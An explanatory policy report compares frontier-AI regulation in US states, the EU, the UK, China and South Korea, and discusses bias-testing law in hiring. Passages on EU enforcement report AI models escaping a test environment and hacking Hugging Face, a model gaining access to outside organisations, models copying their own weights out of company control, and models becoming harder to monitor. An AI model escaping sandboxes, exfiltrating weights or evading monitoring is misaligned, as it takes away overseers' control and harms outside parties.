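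At no point does the company wait for approval. If it never reported the incident to anyone, and each state treated this as a first violation, the maximum penalties would be:

3 × $1 million = $3 million, or 0.15% of its yearly revenue

That is about 13 hours' income. Damage to its reputation, or a lawsuit from someone the model harmed, would probably cost more.

### Attempts to override the state laws

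In 2025, Republicans in Congress put a clause in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a tax and spending bill, that would have blocked most state AI regulation for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it that July. California and New York enacted their laws within the next six months.

Trump then issued an executive order in December 2025 directing the Justice Department to set up an AI litigation task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also threatened to withhold some federal funding from states whose laws the administration considered onerous, and asked for a proposed federal law that would override conflicting state laws. WashU Law's *Comprehensive Schemes* lists child safety, data centre infrastructure and state governments' purchase and use of AI as the areas the proposal had to leave to the states, but does not list frontier model safety.

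An executive order can't repeal a state law. As JD Supra notes, the December order does not itself pre-empt anything, and a challenge would need further agency action or a court case. The Justice Department would also have trouble arguing that SB 53 conflicts with federal law on frontier models, because Congress has not passed one. Another part of the order concerns when federal law on deceptive practices overrides state laws that make companies alter a model's output. That part has little bearing on these three laws, which don't dictate what a model may answer.

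Wilson Sonsini wrote in July 2026 that the federal government had not challenged California's or New York's law. The firm thought Illinois's law might be more open to challenge because it requires an audit, but was unsure whether the administration would sue, given its changing attitude to AI risk. Such a lawsuit has since become harder to justify politically, because Trump asked six companies to accept an independent external auditor in the September accord. His lawyers would be challenging Illinois for requiring something close to what he called "morally binding".

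Illinois went ahead with its bill despite the threat of federal action. The bill's sponsor, state senator Mary Edly-Allen, said, "I don't know if you've met Illinois, but we're pretty independent," according to Fortune.

The main policy argument for overriding the states is that companies shouldn't have to follow 50 different sets of rules. In testimony for the congressional hearing *AI at a Crossroads*, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, urged Congress to set a clear national policy and warned that many states were importing European-style regulation. The argument is fairly weak against the three frontier laws, because the same framework and release report will largely satisfy all of them. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have in effect created a national standard. Lawmakers estimate that the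 three states make up about 40% of the US AI market, according to Dougherty (2026), so a developer could hardly avoid them all. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many companies to follow the strictest common rule everywhere, as many did with European privacy law.

That may not last, because New York's office can add requirements of its own, and Michigan and Massachusetts have been considering similar bills with their own variations. California and New York can also accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard in place of their incident reporting rules. Illinois can accept one in place of its whole law, but only if the federal standard also requires independent audits. Congress could still override the state laws without meeting these conditions.

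### Free speech and interstate commerce

A developer or the federal government could also argue that the laws violate the US Constitution. Rulings on other state laws give some idea of how courts might rule.

The free speech objection is that the state is forcing companies to speak, which the First Amendment limits its power to do. Two 2024 decisions by the federal appeals court that covers California could help a challenge to SB 53. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the court held that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they defined and moderated content such as hate speech and misinformation. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, it reached a similar conclusion about a duty to assess the risk that online services would expose children to harmful content. A developer could argue that "catastrophic risk" is just as contested, and that SB 53 makes it publish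 opinions on the subject.

California can reply that governments have long required companies to disclose facts about their products. The Supreme Court's 1985 decision in *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* gives governments more freedom to require "purely factual and uncontroversial" information in commercial settings. Whether a model helped testers plan a biological attack is a fact about a product and has little to do with which opinions people may post online. Arguing that developers write their own frameworks would not be enough, because the social media companies also wrote their own policies and still won.

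The duty to report incidents confidentially looks easier to defend in court than the duty to publish a judgement about how likely a model is to contribute to a catastrophe, because incident reports are mostly factual and go only to officials. If a court struck down only the publication duties, the states would still receive incident reports, but the public would lose its legal right to see the test results.

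The other objection is that one state shouldn't regulate the whole country's industry. The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce, and courts infer from this that states can't discriminate against out-of-state businesses or burden trade far more than the local benefits justify. New York and Illinois are largely regulating work done in California, and a developer can't easily train a separate model for Illinois.

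The Supreme Court made this argument harder to win in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). It rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though nearly all of the affected farms were in other states. The three AI laws treat local and out-of-state developers alike, and their stated aim is to prevent disasters that could kill residents of the state. A challenger would therefore have to show that the burden clearly exceeds the benefit. That would be difficult for the website report, since most leading developers already published one before the laws existed. It would be a little easier for Illinois's audit, which costs more and has no equivalent in the other two states.

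## What do the European Union and other governments require?

The European Union's AI Act goes further than any US law on frontier models. It requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to run adversarial tests. Since August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has also been able to demand access to a model, order it off the market and fine its developer. The United Kingdom instead depends on cooperation, China makes public chatbots pass a prescribed test of their answers, and South Korea has a frontier law with very small fines.

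### How a model comes to carry "systemic risk"

The EU's closest equivalent to a frontier model is a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of such models. The risk must significantly affect the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. This definition is much broader than that of catastrophic risk in the US state laws, because it sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage. CSIS notes that the EU's approach also covers disrupted infrastructure, violated rights and environmental harm.

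The European Commission's *Article 51* sets out two ways a model can enter the category. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations in total, a tenth of the threshold in the three US state laws.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. This lets it cover small models that are unusually capable for their training compute. The state laws have no such provision.

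The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from its Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. Once the panel sends a "qualified alert" about a concrete risk, the Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, has two weeks to decide whether to act, according to Stieffatre's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*.

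Developers must notify the Commission themselves. Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V* reproduces the rule, which gives them two weeks after a model meets the condition or after "it becomes known that it will be met". The deadline can therefore pass before training has finished. If the Commission learns of a model that its developer hasn't reported, it can designate the model anyway.

To contest the presumption, a developer has to show from the model's capabilities that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission can raise or lower the threshold as technology develops, whereas under the proposed FRONTIER Act in the US, officials could only raise it.

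### The four duties in Article 55

Developers of these models have four duties under Article 55, on top of the documentation that the Act requires for all general-purpose models:

1. Evaluate the model, using standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. This includes "conducting and documenting adversarial testing".
2. Assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, whether they stem from the model's development, its release or its use.
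3. Track and document serious incidents, and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, along with possible corrective measures.
4. Protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

Adversarial testing here means red-teaming, so the first duty requires a developer to red-team its model. None of the three US state laws requires this. A company that skipped red-teaming would break EU law even if it had never promised to do it.

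The EU AI Act doesn't specify who should test a model, how many attacks they should try, how long they should have, or what result is bad enough to delay a release. Recital 114, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, describes evaluation before a model first reaches the market, "through internal or independent external testing". A developer could therefore satisfy the bare text of Article 55 by using its own staff as testers.

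### From duties to steps

Most of the missing detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Signing is voluntary, but until the EU has a formal technical standard, the Act lets developers rely on the Code to show that they comply with Article 55.

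The chapter requires signatories to examine four risks in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive hacking; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The third has no counterpart in the US state laws. For a new model, the process runs roughly like this:

1. The developer writes a safety framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission. The framework defines tiers of risk, usually by what a model can do, and the precautions that each tier needs. The AI Office gets an unredacted copy, unless national security law prevents it.
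2. Evaluators test the model, with lighter tests at points during training and fuller ones before release.
3. The developer compares the results with its tiers, leaves a safety margin, and decides whether the risks are acceptable. If they aren't, it has to add precautions or hold the model back.
4. It sends the AI Office a model report by the time of release. If it is acting in good faith it can send an interim version first and the full one up to 15 business days later.
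5. It keeps watching the model in use, and normally updates the report at least every six months while the model is among its most capable.

The model report must contain the test results and the developer's reasons for considering the risks acceptable. It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. Five samples are too few to check a success rate, but they let an official see what kind of attack the testers tried and what they counted as a failure. California does not require published summaries to include such samples.

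According to Kodama and Chen, the Code also says that evaluators may need a version of the model with minimal safeguards, its written reasoning, information on its training data, the results of earlier tests, and enough staff and computing power. The Code recommends at least 20 business days (about four weeks) of access before release, whereas the 30 days in Trump's Order 14409 are a maximum.

The weak point is step 3, where the developer defines its own tiers and decides what is acceptable, much as in California. The difference is that the AI Office can read the whole argument, and since August 2026 it has been able to act if it disagrees. Developers don't need its approval before release, so once they have sent their report, they can release a model before any official has read it.

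The public sees much less than the AI Office does. The Code asks developers to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and developers can leave out sensitive details.

### When a developer can skip outside evaluators

In addition to its own tests, a signatory has to have independent outside evaluators test each new model. The Code allows two exceptions.

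The first covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already gone through the process. The developer must show, among other things, that the new model outperforms the old one on relevant benchmarks by no more than a negligible margin, and that no other known change is likely to raise the risk. The second covers a developer that looked early for qualified evaluators, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and found none. The developer must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risks are acceptable.

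The first exception makes sense for minor updates, which would otherwise take up the time of the few qualified testers. But the developer makes the comparison, relying heavily on benchmarks. A model with a new kind of dangerous behaviour could look "similarly safe" and so go without the outside testing that might have revealed the behaviour.

Outside testing has been as contentious in Europe as in the United States. CSIS notes that the AI Act itself does not mandate it, so the duty exists only in the Code. The Code still goes further than Illinois's compliance audit, because under the Code, outside evaluators test the model itself.

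### Incident deadlines

Article 55 requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Code turns this into deadlines that depend on the type of harm, as Kodama and Chen set out:

- two days for serious disruption to critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment

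Unlike the US state laws, the Code counts the theft of weights even if nobody is hurt. It also counts cases where a model copies its own weights out of the company's control.

After the first report, the developer must send an update at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and then a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The reports must cover the chain of events, the root cause and the corrective measures.

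### Who signed, and what refusing costs

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the Code, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign at all.

Meta must still comply with Article 55 even though it refused to sign the Code. A developer outside the Code can choose its own methods but has to show that they are "alternative adequate means of compliance". Commission guidelines quoted by Kodama and Chen suggest comparing those methods with the Code's measures to identify gaps. The guidelines also warn that such a developer may face more requests for information and for access to its models, because the AI Office will know less about how the company works.

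### The powers that began in August 2026

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, though models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. For the first year, the Commission could not enforce the duties, so officials could ask for access to a model but could not require it. When Anthropic's Mythos caused alarm in 2026, the EU's cybersecurity agency could study it because Anthropic had offered access, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

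Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to take these steps:

- require documents and information
- require access to a model in order to evaluate it
- require the developer to reduce a risk
- restrict a model's availability in the EU, or have it withdrawn or recalled
- fine the developer

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* adds that the Office can commission independent evaluations with access to source code, and ranks these powers among the most far-reaching that any government has claimed over frontier AI. However, the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* says the Office prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" and use its formal powers only when talks are not enough.

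The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. The Commission can impose it for breaking the rules intentionally or negligently. It can also do so when a company ignores a request for information, gives misleading answers or denies access to a model, as ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* shows. For a developer with $2 billion in yearly revenue, the ceiling would be:

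0.03 × $2 billion = $60 million

That is 20 times the $3 million that the same company could owe for failing to report an incident in all three US states. A withdrawal order could cost the company far more, since it would lose its European customers for that model.

### Has the Commission used them?

So far the AI Office has used only the mildest of its powers, the request for information. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about Article 55. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal analysis, puts the number of recipients at more than 30, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, though the Commission has not published a list. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the requests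 covered security, external evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. The security questions asked whether models ran in environments they could not break out of, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

The AI Office then sent more specific questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. In the summer, OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic had disclosed that a model under test gained access to three outside organisations. Both companies handed over documents voluntarily. Constantin, citing Euronews, writes that the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. In November it asked how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU and what the companies had changed since, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It also asked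 about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

Unnamed sources told Bloomberg that by early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January (summarised in Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies. It had not announced a fine against any developer under these rules.

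Four months is too short to call this reluctance, since a fine based on little evidence could fail in court. But the Office is also small for the job. A Commission official told Soares that it had 145 staff, of whom 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has asked for 38 more staff, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an AI-risk non-profit, argued that the Office should concentrate on the few developers of the most capable models. She expected the first three to six months to "set the tone for years".

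Politics may also slow it down, because most of the relevant developers are American. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened it with serious consequences.

Another difficulty is that the Office gets much of its information from the companies. In a November open letter that Uuk describes, several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urged the EU to build the capacity to check developers' claims about compute and test results. Officials already have the legal power to demand a model and check these claims, but they also need staff who know how to attack the model.

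### Does the Act cover a model that is still being tested?

The cases against OpenAI and Anthropic may depend on how the Act defines "general-purpose AI model". The definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before their release on the market. Both incidents happened during tests, and lawyers have questioned whether the Act applies to them.

The Huxiu analysis lays out the developers' best argument. The Article 55 duties fall on a "provider", defined as somebody who places a model on the market, and placing it on the market means supplying it in the EU for the first time. These definitions suggest that the duties begin at release, however dangerous the model was before.

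The Commission could reply that Article 55 requires developers to assess risks that stem from a model's "development", which would mean little if the duty began only after development ended. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission also reads "placing on the market" broadly. According to its *General FAQ*, the term includes using a model for internal processes that are essential to a service for others or that affect the rights of people in the EU. A model that writes a company's production code might therefore be "on the market" before any customer can use it.

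These replies are stronger if the escaped model was already on sale, because the exclusion for research before release no longer applies. If the model had been used only in the laboratory and did no work for the business, the developers have the better reading of the text, and a court might well agree with them. The Code can't settle this, because it explains how to comply with the Act and can't extend the Act's scope.

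If the developers' reading prevails, EU rules would have a gap when a model is newest and its safeguards are least developed. The US state laws go further on this one point by requiring large developers to send officials summaries of the risk from using models internally.

### What the 2026 amendments changed

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. The regulation was published on 24 July and entered into force three days later, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). It left the rules for frontier models largely unchanged. Article 51 still contains the threshold of 10^25 operations and the Commission's power to designate smaller models. The main delay concerns high-risk systems such as hiring tools, whose rules now start in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

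The most important change for developers of frontier models is in who supervises their products. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* reports that the AI Office now has exclusive responsibility for AI systems built on a general-purpose model when the same provider, or group of companies, developed both. A chatbot that runs on its maker's own model is one example. If such a system counts as high-risk, its provider must report serious incidents directly to the Office, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*.

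This lets one regulator look at the model and the product together, which should help with flaws in the software around a model. It also adds to the workload of the same 145 people.

### The United Kingdom: access by consent

British law sets no threshold for frontier models and does not require them to be tested, so the AI Security Institute relies on developers' consent to test them. This arrangement dates from the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, where leading companies agreed that governments should have a role in testing their models. At a second summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies pledged to publish safety frameworks and to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. Twenty companies have now signed these Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which CSIS ranks among the least demanding of the nine frameworks it compared.

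The institute's tests cover mostly the same topics as the EU's Code. In November 2024, for example, the institute and its US counterpart published a joint evaluation of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they had carried out before the model's release. They tested the model's abilities in biology, hacking and software development, and tried to get past its safeguards.

Relying on consent rather than a statute lets the institute test any model a developer will share, including one that never reaches the market, so it avoids the EU's dispute over definitions. But the developer decides which version to send and when, and can stop sharing models, or can let US agencies test them first, as the US administration has asked.

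The Labour government promised in July 2024 to introduce legislation covering developers of the most powerful models, but two years later the institute still depended on their voluntary cooperation.

### China: a test with a pass mark

China regulates AI services offered to the public and sets no compute threshold. Under the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, a provider must carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities if its service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice this covers most public chatbots. The measures do not apply to companies that develop a model without offering it to the public in China.

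The unusually precise test procedure comes from TC260-003, a technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in February 2024. The committee later developed it into a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect in November 2025. The 2024 document lists 31 risks in five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, infringement of other people's rights, and unreliability in sensitive uses such as medical information.

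The provider, or an assessor it hires, first builds a bank of at least 2,000 test questions that covers all 31 risks. It also writes at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. Then it draws samples:

- Reviewers read the answers to at least 1,000 questions from the main bank, and at least 90% must be acceptable. With exactly 1,000 questions, the model can fail 100 and pass.
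- The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of 300 questions from the first of the smaller banks, or 285.
- It may refuse no more than 5% of 300 questions from the second, or 15.

The last rule stops a provider from passing with a model that refuses everything. The second bank includes questions about China's political system, history and culture, so a chatbot can't just avoid these subjects.

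The provider sends the assessment to its provincial cyberspace office as part of the filing. A covered service can't lawfully open to the public until this process is complete, so the process is closer to prior approval than anything in the EU or the United States. Providers that break the rules face warnings, orders to correct the problem, suspension of the service, and penalties under China's cybersecurity and data laws.

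A fixed pass mark makes the results easy to check and compare. But the test is more like a benchmark than a red-team exercise, because the provider writes the questions in advance. Most of the 31 risks concern the content of answers, so a model could get a perfect score and still be able to find and exploit software flaws on its own. EU evaluators have to look for that kind of ability.

### South Korea: a frontier duty with a small fine

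South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 32 covers AI systems above a training compute threshold, which the government set by decree at 10^26 operations, the same figure as in the US state laws. To be covered, a system must also meet the decree's conditions on how advanced it is and how seriously it could affect people's lives, safety and rights.

The operator of such a system must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The Act does not mention red-teaming here, so a company could in principle assess the risks without an adversarial test. Large foreign companies without a Korean office must appoint a local representative, who is responsible for the submission.

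The maximum fine is light, at 30 million won (about $20,000). If a company neglects these duties, the ministry can investigate and order it to comply, and only a company that ignores the order risks a fine. The government announced that it would not impose fines for at least the first year. For a developer with $2 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be 0.001% of revenue, so the Act depends on companies wanting to stay on good terms with the ministry.

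Arrangements elsewhere are less developed. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), led by Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh for the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation, assessed 24 countries. It found that most had fairly well-prepared institutions but were weaker in technical evaluation and in checking compliance. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near-misses.

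| | Threshold | Required test | Who receives the results | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | More than 10^25 operations, or designation by the Commission | Model evaluation, including adversarial testing | AI Office; the public gets summaries at most | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; restriction, withdrawal or recall |
| United Kingdom | None | None; the AI Security Institute tests by agreement | The institute and the developer | None |
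| China | Public generative AI services that could influence opinion or mobilise people | Security assessment with set question banks and pass rates | Cyberspace authorities | No lawful launch without filing; warnings, suspension, penalties under other laws |
| South Korea | 10^26 operations, plus further conditions | Risk assessment; no particular test | Ministry of Science and ICT | Up to 30 million won for ignoring an order to comply |

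## How do governments require testing for discrimination?

Algorithmic discrimination occurs when the use of an AI system leads to unlawful or unjustified worse treatment of a protected group. Laws against it mostly cover high-risk systems, and in the United States they place most duties on the employers, lenders and landlords who use these systems. Few of these laws require red-teaming. Where they require a test at all, it is usually a statistical comparison between groups.

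### Why the duty usually falls on the user

A developer can test whether its model helps with biological weapons before releasing it, but discrimination is harder to test for in advance. The same program for ranking job applicants might treat men and women alike at a hospital but not at a haulage firm, because the applicants, job descriptions and cut-off scores differ. The employer also holds the records of who applied and who got an interview, and it makes the final decision, so civil rights law held employers responsible long before AI.

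Software makers can be liable too. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge in California ruled in 2024 that a rejected job applicant could sue Workday, which sells screening software, on the theory that it had acted as the employers' agent. The judge did not decide whether the software discriminated.

The two kinds of duty overlap when an employer uses a general model to screen applicants. A red team could send the model pairs of CVs that differ only in the name, and count how often it prefers one name to the other. A developer could run this test before release, without any employer's records. But a good result would not show that every hiring tool built on the model is free of discrimination. If an employer tells the model to mark down career gaps, the model may reject more women even if it ignores names.

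Executive Order 14110 included discriminatory outputs in its definition of red-teaming but left them off the list of subjects on which developers had to report results.

### A bias test in numbers

Suppose a hiring tool recommends 60 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women for an interview. The impact ratio is the lower selection rate divided by the higher one:

0.42 ÷ 0.60 = 0.70

Under a guideline that US agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below four-fifths (0.80) generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. The tool would have had to recommend 48 women to reach that ratio.

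The ratio takes no account of the number of applicants, so it can mislead in both directions:

| Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio | How often chance alone would produce a gap this large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 of 100 | 42 of 100 | 0.70 | About 1% of the time |
| 6 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0.67 | About half the time |
| 6,000 of 10,000 | 5,700 of 10,000 | 0.95 | Less than 0.01% of the time |
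| 99 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 0.81 | Less than 0.01% of the time |

The second tool's failure may be due to chance alone. The last tool passes, although it rejects women 20 times as often as men. Courts therefore usually also consider statistical significance.

Calculating ratios separately for sex and race can also hide disparities between groups defined by both. For example, if a tool selects 60 of 100 black men, 40 of 100 black women, 40 of 100 white men and 60 of 100 white women, it has selected half of each sex and half of each race, so both ratios are 1.0. But black women's selection rate is only 0.67 times that of the most-selected groups.

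Even a low ratio from a large sample doesn't prove that an employer broke the law. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers "disparate impact", which means that a practice that looks neutral screens out one group more than another. A case has three steps:

1. The applicant shows that the practice causes the disparity.
2. The employer has to show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
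3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that would serve the employer's needs and that it refuses to adopt.

An employer could therefore defend a ratio of 0.70 if the tool checked for a licence the job really needs. The dispute over federal policy is largely about the second step.

### The federal reversal

Executive Order 14110 directed several agencies to explain how existing civil rights law applies to AI. In 2024 guidance, for example, the Labor Department warned federal contractors that they remained responsible for hiring decisions made with a vendor's software.

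The strictest duties applied to the government itself. In March 2024 a memorandum from the White House budget office required agencies to test AI that affects people's rights under realistic conditions, look for disparities between groups, and reduce any algorithmic discrimination they found. Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to comply or stop using the system, unless they had an extension or a waiver. The Trump administration replaced the memorandum in April 2025. The new version still requires agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it, but drops the separate duty to look for and reduce algorithmic discrimination.

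The same month, Trump ordered agencies to make disparate-impact cases a low priority. In July 2025 he signed an order titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which lets agencies buy only language models that follow principles of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". One of its examples of bias was a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures. The order applies only to federal purchases, so developers can still sell other customers models that don't follow these principles.

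Trump applied the same idea to the states in his December 2025 order against state AI laws. He argued that Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination might force models to produce false results to avoid unequal effects on protected groups. He also asked the Federal Trade Commission to explain when federal law on deception overrides such laws. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that a federal proposal in July 2026 again singled out Colorado's ban, which the state had already repealed.

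Since 1991, Title VII has barred employers from adjusting test scores or using different cut-offs by race or sex, which would be the crudest way to improve the ratio of selection rates between groups. A more reasonable worry is that an employer might replace an accurate tool with a less accurate one because its lawyers prefer the ratio. But employers can also improve the ratio without making the tool less accurate, by removing a factor that never predicted performance.

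The administration has since moved to rescind the four-fifths guideline. On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which contain it, rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII. The government's personnel office removed the guidelines from its own hiring regulations in July, according to NT Lakis. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, then sent a plan to rescind them to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The National Law Review reports that final action was projected for November 2026 and that the rescission would take effect in January 2027. There was no public sign of a final vote by early December.

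Rescission would not change Title VII, which Congress amended in 1991 to include disparate impact. Constangy's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) advises employers to keep monitoring their ratios because applicants can still sue.

Opponents of the doctrine argue that a disparity proves very little. *Restoring Equal Treatment Under the Law* (America First Policy Institute, 2026) argues that almost any neutral policy is likely to produce unequal results for some group. The Justice Department adds that the guidelines push employers to discriminate to balance their numbers. Burrows, a former EEOC chair, defends the doctrine in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026). She argues that the law is right to judge any screening device by whether it measures what the job requires.

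The second step of a Title VII case already answers much of the first objection, because an employer whose tool measures real job requirements can usually keep it. The Justice Department's opinion would weaken that step. Former EEOC officials, in a reply summarised by Husch Blackwell, object that the opinion treats selection procedures as "presumptively job-related" and would prohibit only those with no plausible link to the job. They add that it relies on a concurring opinion by Justice Antonin Scalia that no other justice joined. If courts accepted the department's standard, an applicant whose group had a ratio of 0.70 would have to show that a program whose workings are secret had no plausible connection to the job, which few applicants could do.

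### New York City's bias audits

New York City has required bias audits of hiring software since July 2023. Under its Local Law 144, an employer may use an automated tool for hiring or promotion only if an independent auditor has checked it within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations such as black women, but not by age or disability.

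The law sets no pass mark for the audit, and NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) confirms that it does not require any particular response to the results. An employer could publish an impact ratio of 0.40 and keep using the tool, though anyone who wanted to sue could use that ratio as evidence. The audit can also rely on other employers' data in some cases, such as when the employer has never used the tool before.

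Few employers have published the required audit results or notices. Fleischer-Black's *NYC AI Audit Law* found results from five companies soon after enforcement began. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant would. They found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and the required notices from 13.

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not use such software. The law also covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool does. If a recruiter makes the final choice, the employer can conclude that it is exempt without telling anyone, so an outsider can't distinguish an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the law. An employer that gets a bad ratio also has a reason to decide that it is exempt, so the published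 audits probably show better results than the tools would get in general.

New York City has done little to check whether companies comply with its AI hiring law. The New York State Comptroller reviewed the first two years of enforcement and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials had examined 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 instances of potential non-compliance, according to AI Audits USA, a website about the law. The city mostly waited for complaints, but candidates who never learn that software rejected them don't know to complain. The city has since agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

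### Colorado drops the duty to prevent discrimination

Colorado's more ambitious AI Act of 2024 would have required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and users to assess their systems' impact every year. The law never took effect. The legislature delayed its start from February to 30 June 2026, and Elon Musk's company xAI sued to stop it. The consultancy Enterprise DNA reports that the Justice Department joined the suit. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April.

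Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, unless xAI's pending case delays it, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes. Under the text, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, an organisation that uses automated technology in decisions about jobs, housing, credit and similar matters must:

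- tell people that it uses the technology
- explain an unfavourable decision, and the technology's part in it, within 30 days
- tell anyone who asks how to correct wrong personal data
- offer a human review where "commercially reasonable"
- keep records for three years

Developers must give these organisations instructions and a description of the system's known limits, but nobody has to run a bias test or an impact assessment. The new law is better described as a retreat from regulation, because it no longer requires anyone to measure outcomes across groups. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) instead presents it as a shift from regulating the technology to regulating its outcomes.

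Liability may instead encourage developers and users to test. Discrimination remains illegal under other Colorado laws, and the new law divides liability between the developer and the user according to their fault. It also voids most contract terms that would make one of them pay for the other's discrimination. However, a rejected applicant still has to find the pattern of discrimination and prove it.

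General chatbots are exempt if nobody markets or intends them for consequential decisions and their terms forbid that use. If an employer ignores those terms and has a chatbot rank its applicants, the developer would probably not be liable, because the law does not hold developers responsible for uses they did not intend. The employer probably can't use the exemption, because it covers only technology that no "person" intends for a consequential decision, and the employer is a person who intends that use.

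Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. The legislature gave his department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take two-fifths of one employee's time. Until 2030, most offenders get 60 days to fix a violation before he can sue.

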